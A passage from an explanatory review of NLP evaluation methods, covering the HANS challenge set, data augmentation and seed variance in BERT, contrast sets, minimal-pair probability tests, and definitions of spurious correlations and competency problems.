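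BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM scored at least 99%, and SPINN at least 90%. These architectures can evidently represent the distinctions that HANS requires, so their earlier failures must have come largely from what they learned from MNLI. BERT and ESIM also kept their accuracy on MNLI.

DA is the exception. It got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. These results reflect a limit of its architecture. DA has no information about word order, so "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" are the same input to it. If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", DA has to give both hypotheses the same label, and one of them will be wrong.

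The other three models might have memorized the templates. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment five times, leaving out six of the thirty templates each time and testing on those six. In some cases they left out both the entailed and the non-entailed version of a construction, which shows whether BERT learned to tell them apart. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI alone and on MNLI with the added examples.

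| Construction left out | Entailment is correct: MNLI only | Entailment is correct: with additions | Entailment is wrong: MNLI only | Entailment is wrong: with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (The judge behind the manager saw the doctors) | 100% | 100% | 25% | 97% |
| Relative clause (The actors called the banker who the tourists saw) | 99% | 100% | 18% | 84% |
| Adverb (certainly, probably) | 100% | 96% | 8% | 84% |
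| Clause after a verb (remembered that, said that) | 99% | 43% | 22% | 98% |
| Clause after a linking word (because, unless) | 100% | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| Main clause beside it (although, unless) | 100% | 97% | 0% | 17% |

For prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs, BERT learned to distinguish the two cases without seeing either in the added data. For clauses after "because" and "unless", BERT had started to reject nearly all examples, including the ones it should have accepted, so its non-entailment score of 100%, the best in the table, is misleading.

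Passives show the same problem more clearly. In one experiment the added data contained only entailed passives, and in another it contained only non-entailed ones. Both times, BERT gave every passive the label it had seen with passives in the added data, so it got 0% of the passives with the other label right.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons that others had written, with different vocabulary and often implausible content. For example, BERT had to decide whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the same sentence with the animals reversed. On non-entailed pairs, the added examples raised accuracy from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. The researchers suggest that this is because most HANS sentences are short. BERT had therefore learned something that applied beyond the templates, but it depended on features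 irrelevant to inference, such as sentence length.

### Teaching one construction and testing the others

Adding 30,000 examples makes it hard to tell whether BERT learned the relevant grammar from them or already knew it. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Under the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, pretraining did not give BERT the necessary information about sentence structure. BERT would then need many examples of each construction, and learning one would help little with the others. Under the "missed connection" hypothesis, BERT has this information, but training on MNLI did little to make the model use it. A few examples of one construction should then improve its accuracy on several.

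The researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained 15 copies of BERT with each amount. They compared these with the average of 100 copies trained on MNLI alone.

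Accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps rose from 19% to 53% with 101 examples and to 100% with 405. On all the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, it rose from 28% to 73% with the largest set. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the swap and not just from training on odd sentences.

Part of the improvement came from BERT answering "entailment" less often in general, as in the earlier experiment. The next table shows the share of pairs that BERT labelled "entailment", calculated from the accuracies for the largest set.

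| Construction | Entailment is correct: before | Entailment is correct: after | Entailment is wrong: before | Entailment is wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100% | 86% | 59% | 11% |
| Relative clause | 99% | 89% | 67% | 17% |
| Conjunction | 83% | 66% | 55% | 19% |
| Passive | 100% | 67% | 99% | 87% |

BERT became much better at telling the two cases apart for prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, although the added data contained only swaps. This supports the missed-connection hypothesis for these constructions. For passives, BERT ended up accepting wrong hypotheses more often than correctly reversed ones. A wrong hypothesis for "The senators were helped by the managers" would be that the senators helped the managers. BERT may have learned that the noun before the verb does the action, which is true of most English sentences but not of passives.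 Min and colleagues think BERT's pretraining may not have given it a good enough representation of passives.

Little of the improvement carried over to the other two heuristics, either. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% for the subsequence heuristic and from 13% to 18% for the constituent heuristic.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. People who misread the sentence about Jerry's violin still know English grammar, and they would have answered better if the sentence had been clearer. Similarly, a model may fail a challenge set because of how the test presents the problem, even if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure.

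There is some evidence that BERT can represent syntax that it fails to use on a challenge set. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, which requires finding the verb's subject. Yet the copy they trained on MNLI got 0% on subject-object swaps. They think training on MNLI, which is far smaller than BERT's pretraining data, is unlikely to have removed much of what BERT could represent. More probably, MNLI didn't make clear that subjects and objects matter for entailment.

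The usual reply is that researchers can control for the demands of the test. HANS uses plausible sentences and verbs that are common in MNLI, so strange content and unknown verbs can't explain the errors. The two label checks rule out confusion about the answer format. Extra training on a few examples is also a control, because it gives a model some of the practice and instruction that people normally get before an experiment. If a failure disappears after training on 405 examples of one construction, and accuracy also rises on other constructions, the model probably already had much of the necessary ability. If the failure remains, as it did for passives, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

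Controls can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of, so they can't show that a failure has nothing to do with the test. How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about what a model can do or what it does. A low HANS score is poor evidence that BERT can't distinguish subjects from objects. But the claim that a model's answers depend on word overlap is only about its behavior, so it can be true even if the model could use word order. A model that could use word order but answers from overlap will still be wrong when the two conflict.

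### One hundred copies of the same model

The original HANS study trained one copy of BERT. McCoy and colleagues later trained 100 copies with the same architecture, pretrained weights and training data. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the final classifier, which turns BERT's output into a label.

The copies' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But their accuracy varied widely on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs.

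| Non-entailed construction | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

If the researchers had trained the best copy first, they would have found that it rejects two thirds of subject-object swaps, and might have concluded that BERT usually takes account of word order. If they had trained the worst copy first, they would have concluded that BERT never does. Either conclusion would be true of the copy they tested but not of BERT in general. A challenge-set result therefore describes one trained model, and doesn't automatically apply to the architecture, the dataset, or even a second model that the same code produces from the same data.

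Some failures appeared in all 100 copies. None scored above 4% on passives, or above 3% when the hypothesis was the main clause of an "unless" sentence or one of two clauses joined by "or". It is reasonable to attribute these failures to the combination of this pretrained BERT with MNLI. But all the copies began from a single pretraining run, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating the pretraining too would make the results vary more.

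The spread also affects comparisons between models. If one architecture scores 20% on swaps and another scores 50%, the difference could be due to chance in training. Researchers need to train several copies of each architecture to find out.

### Evidence from inside the models

The 100 copies let researchers check whether different scores on HANS correspond to differences inside the models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) did this by studying the loss surface. A model's loss measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels, and every setting of the model's weights has a loss. If we picture the settings as positions on a map and the loss as the height of the ground, training moves the model downhill until it settles in a low region, or basin.

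To find out whether two trained models A and B are in the same basin, the researchers mixed their weights in different proportions:

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

They then computed the loss L of each mixture. If there is a ridge between the two models, some mixtures will have a higher loss than we would expect from the losses of A and B. The height of the ridge is

barrier(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B)) ]

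Using only MNLI data, the researchers measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models, then used these measurements to sort the models into a group of 88 and a group of 12. On HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the larger group got 30.1% right on average and the smaller group 9.6%. No model in the smaller group scored above about 16%.

The sorting provides evidence beyond the HANS scores because it didn't use HANS. It suggests that training led to two distinct kinds of solution and that the variation in scores is not just noise. But the loss surface doesn't show what either kind of solution is. Juneja and colleagues needed HANS to interpret the groups, so the internal evidence depends on the behavioral test it is supposed to support.

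The groups also do not divide neatly into models with a heuristic and models without one. An average of 30.1% is still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Models in the large group also tended to do worse on non-entailed constituents, which suggests that they had learned the constituent heuristic. Juneja and colleagues describe the large group as using heuristics that require some knowledge of sentence structure, and the small group as relying on unordered sets of words.

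Their other results also call for caution. The two groups differed slightly in MNLI accuracy (84.4% and 83.9%), so the basins may partly reflect how good the models are in general. BERT models trained to detect paraphrases also formed two groups, but these scored almost the same on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions (F1 of 43.6% and 42.4%). The researchers acknowledge that word overlap may not be the right way to describe how those groups differ. RoBERTa models trained on MNLI did better on the lexical-overlap pairs and formed no clear groups.

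Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the models diverge. They took the ten copies with the highest lexical-overlap scores and the ten with the lowest, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining two copies near the start barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. When the first copy supplied more than about 75% of the layers, accuracy fell significantly if the two copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. In a statistical comparison of the copies' internal representations, the groups also differed mainly in the later layers. All the copies therefore seem to process sentences similarly at first and to differ in how they use the result. This fits the missed-connection hypothesis, although a difference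 in late layers could have other causes.

The most direct evidence comes from switching off parts of a model. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) studied a small group of attention heads, components that pass information between the words of an input, which may detect word overlap. In a model that handled subject-object swaps well, switching off one of these heads lowered accuracy on swaps by more than 40%, and switching off three made accuracy on the challenge data collapse. The heads that allow the model to generalize better apparently build on the ones associated with the heuristic. If so, a model can pass the swap test while still using word overlap as one step toward its answer.

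## What do contrast sets measure that an ordinary test set does not?

Contrast sets measure whether a model's answer changes when a small edit changes the correct one. An ordinary test set can't show this, because its items differ from one another in many ways. If a model depends entirely on a cue that the edit leaves in place, it will give the same answer before and after, and one of those answers will be wrong. Unlike HANS, a contrast set doesn't require anyone to name a heuristic in advance, but a failure alone doesn't reveal which cue the model used.

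### The inputs around a test item

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a map on which every possible input is a point, and a winding border separates the points with one correct label from those with another. A dataset covers only parts of the map. In those parts, a straight line may separate the labels almost as well as the true border, so a model that has learned the line will still do well on the test.

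Language varies too much for anyone to test a model on every possible input. Gardner and colleagues therefore pick one test item, the pivot, and test the model on slightly edited copies of it. If an edit changes the correct label but the model gives both versions the same label, the model has misplaced the boundary between labels near the pivot.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" defines the local decision boundary of a pivot, the original test example, as all the inputs near it with their correct labels. A contrast set samples only a few of these inputs, so a model that labels the whole set correctly may still be wrong on others nearby, while a single error is enough to show that the model gets part of the boundary wrong.

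Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's designers write the edits, ideally before releasing it, because they know which abilities it is meant to test, and this is hard to explain to crowd workers. A program could make some edits that keep the label the same, but to change the correct answer reliably, it would usually need to be able to do the task already. Writing the edits by hand is manageable, since for most of the datasets Gardner and colleagues tried, an edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for a thousand edits.

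The writers should also work without seeing a model's answers. Otherwise they would tend to keep the edits that fooled that model, and a later model with different weaknesses might look better than it is. Gardner and colleagues do allow writers to try a few edits on a model at the start, to find out which phenomena are worth their time.

One of their datasets, MATRES, asks which of two events in a news article happened first. The table shows a test sentence and two edits of it, with two simple rules a model might follow. The rules are illustrations and don't come from the study.

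| Sentence | What happened first | Rule: the event mentioned first happened first | Rule: "followed" is always the later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | picked | wrong | right |
| Once Colonel Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression. | picked | right | right |
| Colonel Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | followed | right | wrong |

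The first edit reverses the order in which the sentence mentions the events but not the order in which they happened. The second replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order in which they happened. Each rule gets only two of the three sentences right.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every member right, including the original. Suppose there are 100 sets, each with a test item and one edited copy, and two models each get 150 of the 200 items right. Both are 75% accurate, but their consistency can differ. If the first model's 50 errors fall in 25 sets, its consistency is 75%, while if the second model's errors are spread over 50 sets, its consistency is 50%.

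- Model A's 50 errors fall in 50 different pairs. It gets the other 50 pairs entirely right, so its consistency is 50%.
- Model B's 50 errors are both members of 25 pairs. It gets the other 75 pairs entirely right, so its consistency is 75%.

If there are only two labels and every edit changes the correct one, Model A gave the same answer to both members of 50 pairs, as we would expect if its answers depended on something the edits left unchanged. Model B changed its answer in all 100 pairs but got both answers wrong in 25 of them. This is a different problem from Model A's, but we can't distinguish the two problems by accuracy.

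More generally, if a model gets a share p of the originals and a share q of the edited copies right, its consistency c on pairs must satisfy

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(p, q)

If errors on the two members of a pair were unrelated, the consistency c would be about p × q, the product of the accuracies on each member, or 56% for a model that is 75% accurate on both. A value well below p × q means that the model tends to get exactly one member right. With two labels, a model that ignores the edits has 50% accuracy and 0% consistency, while one that guesses at random has 50% accuracy and about 25% consistency.

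Consistency also depends on the size of the sets, because a set counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. If a model is 75% accurate and its errors are independent, it would get about 24% of five-member sets entirely right.

### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. The table gives the scores for seven of them, in percent. The scores are accuracies for the film reviews, the arguments and MATRES, and other measures of correctness for the rest.

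| Dataset and task | Model: original | Model: edited | Model: consistency | People: original | People: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES: how does a stated cause and effect apply to a new case? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
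| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| DROP: questions about numbers and events in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| UD English: which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |

On the other three datasets, the models scored between 15 and 24 points lower on the edited items.

The human scores help rule out the possibility that the edited items are simply harder. The researchers tested themselves on at least 100 original items and as many edited ones, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same four datasets. Because the researchers are specialists, their scores don't show how much harder the edited items would be for most people.

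A breakdown of 100 edited DROP items suggests that the model's score did not fall mainly because the questions became harder. Some did become harder because the writers added reasoning steps, but the model scored 67.5% on those, compared with 53.2% when the writers had inverted part of the question (for example, "shortest" to "longest") and 47.3% when they had changed the order of events. Changing the order of events makes a shortcut fail. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can often answer them without working out the dates.

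The parsing results give the clearest sign of a model ignoring the edits. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". There were 150 such pairs, so the percentages in the table correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edited sentences and 26 pairs with both correct. The parser therefore got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs. If its errors on the original and edited sentences had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 45 pairs instead of 26.

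Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed preference for how to parse each combination, such as "demanded talks with", and made little use of the words that came next. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test. Each combination is rare in ordinary text, so a larger ordinary test set might never have exposed the problem.

### Mirroring a whole dataset

A manual edit leaves some cues in place and may disturb others. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used a dataset whose structure makes it possible to cancel one whole class of cues exactly. Each item in the dataset, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, gives a claim, a reason, and two possible warrants, which are statements that might connect the reason to the claim. The system has to choose the right warrant. In one item, the claim is "Google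 is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

BERT got 77% right in the best of 20 training runs, and 71% in the median run. People without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for words that gave the answer away. For each word, they measured

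- coverage: the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the word
- productivity: the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one.

For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. But in the test set its productivity was only 52%, so choosing the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessing would score about 52%. BERT must have used more than this one word, because it still reached 71% when Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone.

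The wrong warrant always supports the opposite of the claim, so to remove these cues they added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the wrong warrant the right one. For example, when the claim is negated to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant becomes "all other search engines redirect to Google". Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so any rule based only on the warrants will score exactly 50%.

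BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, and its median to about 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The result shows that what BERT learned from the original data was almost useless once the claim mattered, but it is less clear that BERT ignored the claim. A model that always chose the same warrant for an item and its mirror image would score 50%, but so would one that responded to the change of claim at random. Contrast consistency would distinguish the two models, because the first would score 0% and the second about 25%.

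Mirroring doesn't cancel cues that combine the claim with a warrant. In the Google example, the rule "choose the warrant with 'not' if the claim contains 'not', and the other one if it doesn't" gets both versions right. BERT scored above chance when Niven and Kao included negated items in its training data, and they attribute this to such cues. For their main result they therefore trained BERT on the original items, where these combinations are distributed differently.

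### A shortcut that models could use but may not

A contrast set can also provide evidence that a model does not use a shortcut. Large language models often do better than chance on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer options. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) investigated whether this ability explains which models rank highest when they also see the question.

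One test set consists of pairs of questions with identical options but different right answers. To build it, a program searched 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense datasets and linked two questions if the right answer to each was nearly the same as a wrong option of the other. For example, one pair has the options "the sun" and "rain". The sun is the right answer to the question of what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and rain is the right answer to the question of what increases moisture. The program then selected as many linked pairs as it could without using any question twice, which produced 820 questions. A model that considers only the options will give the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it will get half of the 820 right.

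Balepur and Rudinger tested twelve models from six families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma. They reasoned that a model that relied on the options much more than the others would fall in the rankings on the contrast set. None fell markedly. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that appear in the same order in both:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

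The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the models' results on the contrast set and on the ordinary test set was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 pairs that twelve models form, only about four changed order with five examples and about three with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models do not rely on the options alone when they can see the question.

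The rankings support a narrower conclusion, that it is unlikely some models owe their position to this shortcut. If all twelve relied on it to a similar degree, their order could stay the same. Consistency on the pairs would be more direct evidence, because a model that ignored the question would get no pair entirely right. The study still makes an important distinction between having a shortcut available and using it, since a model that can answer without the question may not use the shortcut when it can read the question.

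### Minimal pairs scored by probability

The tests so far compare a model's answers with correct ones. A language model also assigns a probability to any string of words, which lets researchers test it without asking it anything. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs of sentences from templates, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For a sentence X with words x₁ to xₙ, the score is

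score(X) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

A sentence's probability alone doesn't show whether it is grammatical, because a grammatical sentence can be improbable if it is long or contains rare words. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) points out that the probabilities of two minimally different sentences can be compared directly, because most of these influences are the same for both.

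Unlike scoring answers, this method requires no training on the task, so researchers don't have to ask whether the model learned a shortcut from the task's own data. Each item also contains its own contrast, so a model can't pass by giving both sentences the same response, though one that chooses at random will pass about half the pairs.

Marvin and Linzen tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that was trained on Wikipedia text. It got 94% of the simple pairs right, but only 50% when a clause such as "that the parents love" separated the verb from its subject. The templates include every combination of singular and plural nouns, and comparing accuracy across these combinations gives some indication of why. The table shows the accuracy for each one, with the predictions of two simple rules.

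| Grammatical sentence | LSTM | People | Rule: agree with the nearest noun | Rule: always use the singular verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes laughs. | 83% | 96% | right | right |
| The author that the ministers like laughs. | 51% | 90% | wrong | right |
| The authors that the minister likes laugh. | 18% | 77% | wrong | wrong |
| The authors that the ministers like laugh. | 50% | 80% | right | wrong |

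A model that followed each rule half the time would score 100%, 50%, 0% and 50%, which is close to the LSTM's results. Marvin and Linzen also describe both tendencies. The LSTM's overall score of 50% looks like guessing, but its scores on the four combinations show that it wasn't. Other mixtures of rules could produce similar scores, so the match doesn't prove that the LSTM used these two rules.

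Some of their pairs were less well controlled. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but their opening words also differ in frequency. A model that only counts short sequences of words got 6% of such pairs right, apparently because "most students" is more common than "no students". So it is hard to attribute a low score on these pairs to grammar.

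*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. GPT-2, the best model tested, picked the acceptable sentence in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people. It nearly matched people on subject-verb agreement (89.0% against 90.9%). It did much worse on "islands", parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move (70.6% against 84.9%). For instance, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is acceptable, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not.

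Researchers still use BLiMP. For example, *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) applies it to models designed to work out sentence structure for themselves.

Warstadt and colleagues warn that success on one set doesn't show that a model knows a rule. A question word such as "what" needs a gap later in the sentence, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "find" has no object. The word "that" allows no such gap. The models mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it had a gap it shouldn't have, so either set alone would have given the wrong impression. A model that had learned how question words relate to gaps should handle both cases.

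### Preferring a sentence and producing it

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for often producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure. When Warstadt and colleagues introduced BLiMP, they acknowledged that the templates occasionally produce implausible sentences. They argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still reflects grammar. But the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences it would never write may not predict its actual output.

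Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested this by using the method to look for faults they knew were very rare. One was replacing German nouns with "Ding" ("thing"). They took human translations from English, replaced a random noun in each with "Ding", and checked which version a translation model scored higher. The score was the average log-probability per word or word piece, so a score closer to zero means a more probable translation.

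In one example, the model's own translation was correct and scored −0.09. A human translation, also correct but with different words for "committee" and "appointment", scored −3.61. Replacing the human translation's word for "appointment" with "Ding" raised the score to −2.34, so the model failed the test, although it would have written neither of these two sentences.

On the human translations, a small model trained to imitate a larger one scored the correct version higher in 94.7% of pairs. Its errors on the other 5.3% would suggest a noticeable tendency to write "Ding", which the model didn't have. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from other systems' translations, which are closer to what the model would write, the score rose to 98.7%. On pairs that test for omitted clauses, a fault that translation systems do have, it rose from 71.3% to only 86.3%. The change therefore removed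 most of the false alarms, and the test still detected the real fault.

They recommend pairs based on machine translations for predicting a model's output, and pairs based on human translations for testing how it handles unlikely input. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) finds a similar difference in grammar. Language models still had trouble with subject-verb agreement for verbs they were unlikely to produce, but they conjugated likely verbs correctly with high probability.

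Asking the model directly is another kind of measurement. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares the probabilities of the two sentences with the model's "Yes" or "No" answers to whether each is a good sentence of English and, as its title indicates, does not treat the two methods as interchangeable.

The choice of strings matters outside grammar too. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) compares the probabilities of all the numbers on a rating scale, for example to judge whether a statement is causal. Katz notes that a model may divide the probability of one answer among several spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". If the test counts only one spelling, a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one.

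## When is a correlation between a feature and a label spurious?

A correlation is spurious if a model should not rely on it, but researchers disagree about which correlations those are. Anyone who tests for shortcut use has to take a position when they decide what the model should do if the feature changes. For instance, "sleeping" and "no" both predict contradiction in SNLI, so we could call both artifacts, but a model that ignored "no" couldn't do the task.

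The frequency with which a word and a label occur together can't show whether their correlation is spurious. If 80% of the reviews that contain a word are positive, the word may make reviews positive, or it may name something that most reviewers happen to like. As Kaushik and colleagues point out, standard statistical learning has no concept that distinguishes these cases, since training favors any feature that helps predict the label.

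In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually one that isn't causal. Machine learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it fails in new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%), or isn't one a person would use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

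The reasons for calling a correlation spurious can conflict. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group predicts abuse and will probably do so in new data too, but a filter that relied on this would remove many innocent comments. The most common criterion, that the correlation fails in new data, is also incomplete. No correlation holds in all conceivable data, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean.

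### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a definition that requires no judgment about individual words. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no feature on its own carries information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every feature xᵢ,

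p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2

The features are usually words. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but it can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "far from". Someone who understands English wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to anyone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. But they want to measure whether a system understands how words combine, and the correlation lets a system succeed without that understanding.

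Real datasets depart from this ideal because the people who produce them have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as a person drawing examples from an unbiased source and rejecting some of them. For example, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the person discards the review with probability r and draws again. The researchers claim only that the resulting data look similar to what annotators produce, not that annotators work this way.

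To see the effect, consider only the reviews that contain "amazing". Half of those from the ideal source are positive, and the person keeps all of them. The other half are negative, and the person keeps a share 1 − r. The probability that a review with "amazing" is positive is therefore

p(positive | "amazing") = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1/2)(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

If r = 0.5, this is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Out of 200 such reviews, the person keeps all 100 positive ones and 50 of the negative ones, so 100 of the remaining 150 are positive. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at two thirds.

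### Why large datasets expose small biases

A share above one half could also be due to chance. To check, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test that compares the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀, given n occurrences of the word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose 52% of the reviews containing a given word are positive, which would happen if a person rejected about 8% of the negative ones. With 100 occurrences, z = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and chance easily explains this. With 10,000 occurrences, z = 0.02/0.005 = 4, which would happen by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. The bias is the same size in both cases, but only the larger dataset has enough examples to detect it.

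Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. With so many words, some would pass the usual threshold by chance, so they used a much stricter one. They still found very many words that predict a label. The two strongest cues for neutral were "for" and "to", and the strongest for entailment was "there". Earlier researchers had looked for words that nearly always occur with one label, such as "nobody", so they missed common words with a slight bias.

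Models seem to learn these slight biases too. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI single words as its whole input. It assigned each label a higher probability for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. This is consistent with the idea that more data lets a model learn smaller biases, although the two models also differed in design. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

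They also tested combinations of a verb and a preposition, and found that many of them predict which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. This could explain why the parser in the contrast-set experiments had a fixed preference for combinations like "demanded talks with". When "have" appears with "of", the phrase almost never belongs to the verb, but the researchers don't count this as an artifact because English grammar nearly determines the answer. This exception is sensible, but making it requires some knowledge of grammar, and the definition was supposed to work without such judgments.

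### When do edits remove a word's correlation?

The same model can be used to work out how minimal edits affect a biased dataset. Suppose editors write one altered copy of each of the 150 reviews with "amazing", of which 100 are positive, and leave that word in place. The effect on the bias depends on how often an edit changes the correct label.

| Edits that change the label | Positive share of the copies | Positive share of originals and copies together |
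|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 50% | 58% |
| All | 33% | 50% |

The edited copies have the original bias in reverse if every edit changes the label, and no bias if half of the edits do.

Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version. Let s be the probability that the label changed, given that the word is in the edited text, and let e be the probability that the editor added the word rather than keeping it. If these quantities are independent of each other and of the other features, the word carries no information in the edited data exactly when

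r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) = 0

So either the original data had no bias (r = 0), or the editors inserted every occurrence of the word themselves (e = 1), or edits changed the label half the time (s = 1/2). The researchers consider only the last practical and recommend that editors aim for it.

This condition covers only the edited copies. As the last column of the table shows, researchers who combine the copies with the originals should change every label if the word stays in place. In practice, the word often doesn't stay in place. An editor who makes a positive review negative is likely to delete "amazing", and then the changes to the word and the label are no longer independent. Gardner and colleagues concede that human edits can't realistically meet their assumptions.

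They compared two of the contrast sets from the 2020 study. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the median word had an s of 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions correlated detectably with the answer. For the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and words in the edited reviews were about as predictive of the label as words in the originals.

### Can balancing go far enough?

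Pairs of words can mislead a model, just as single words can. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. But a model can still memorize the four pairs. It may then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it has no basis for labeling "good" alone.

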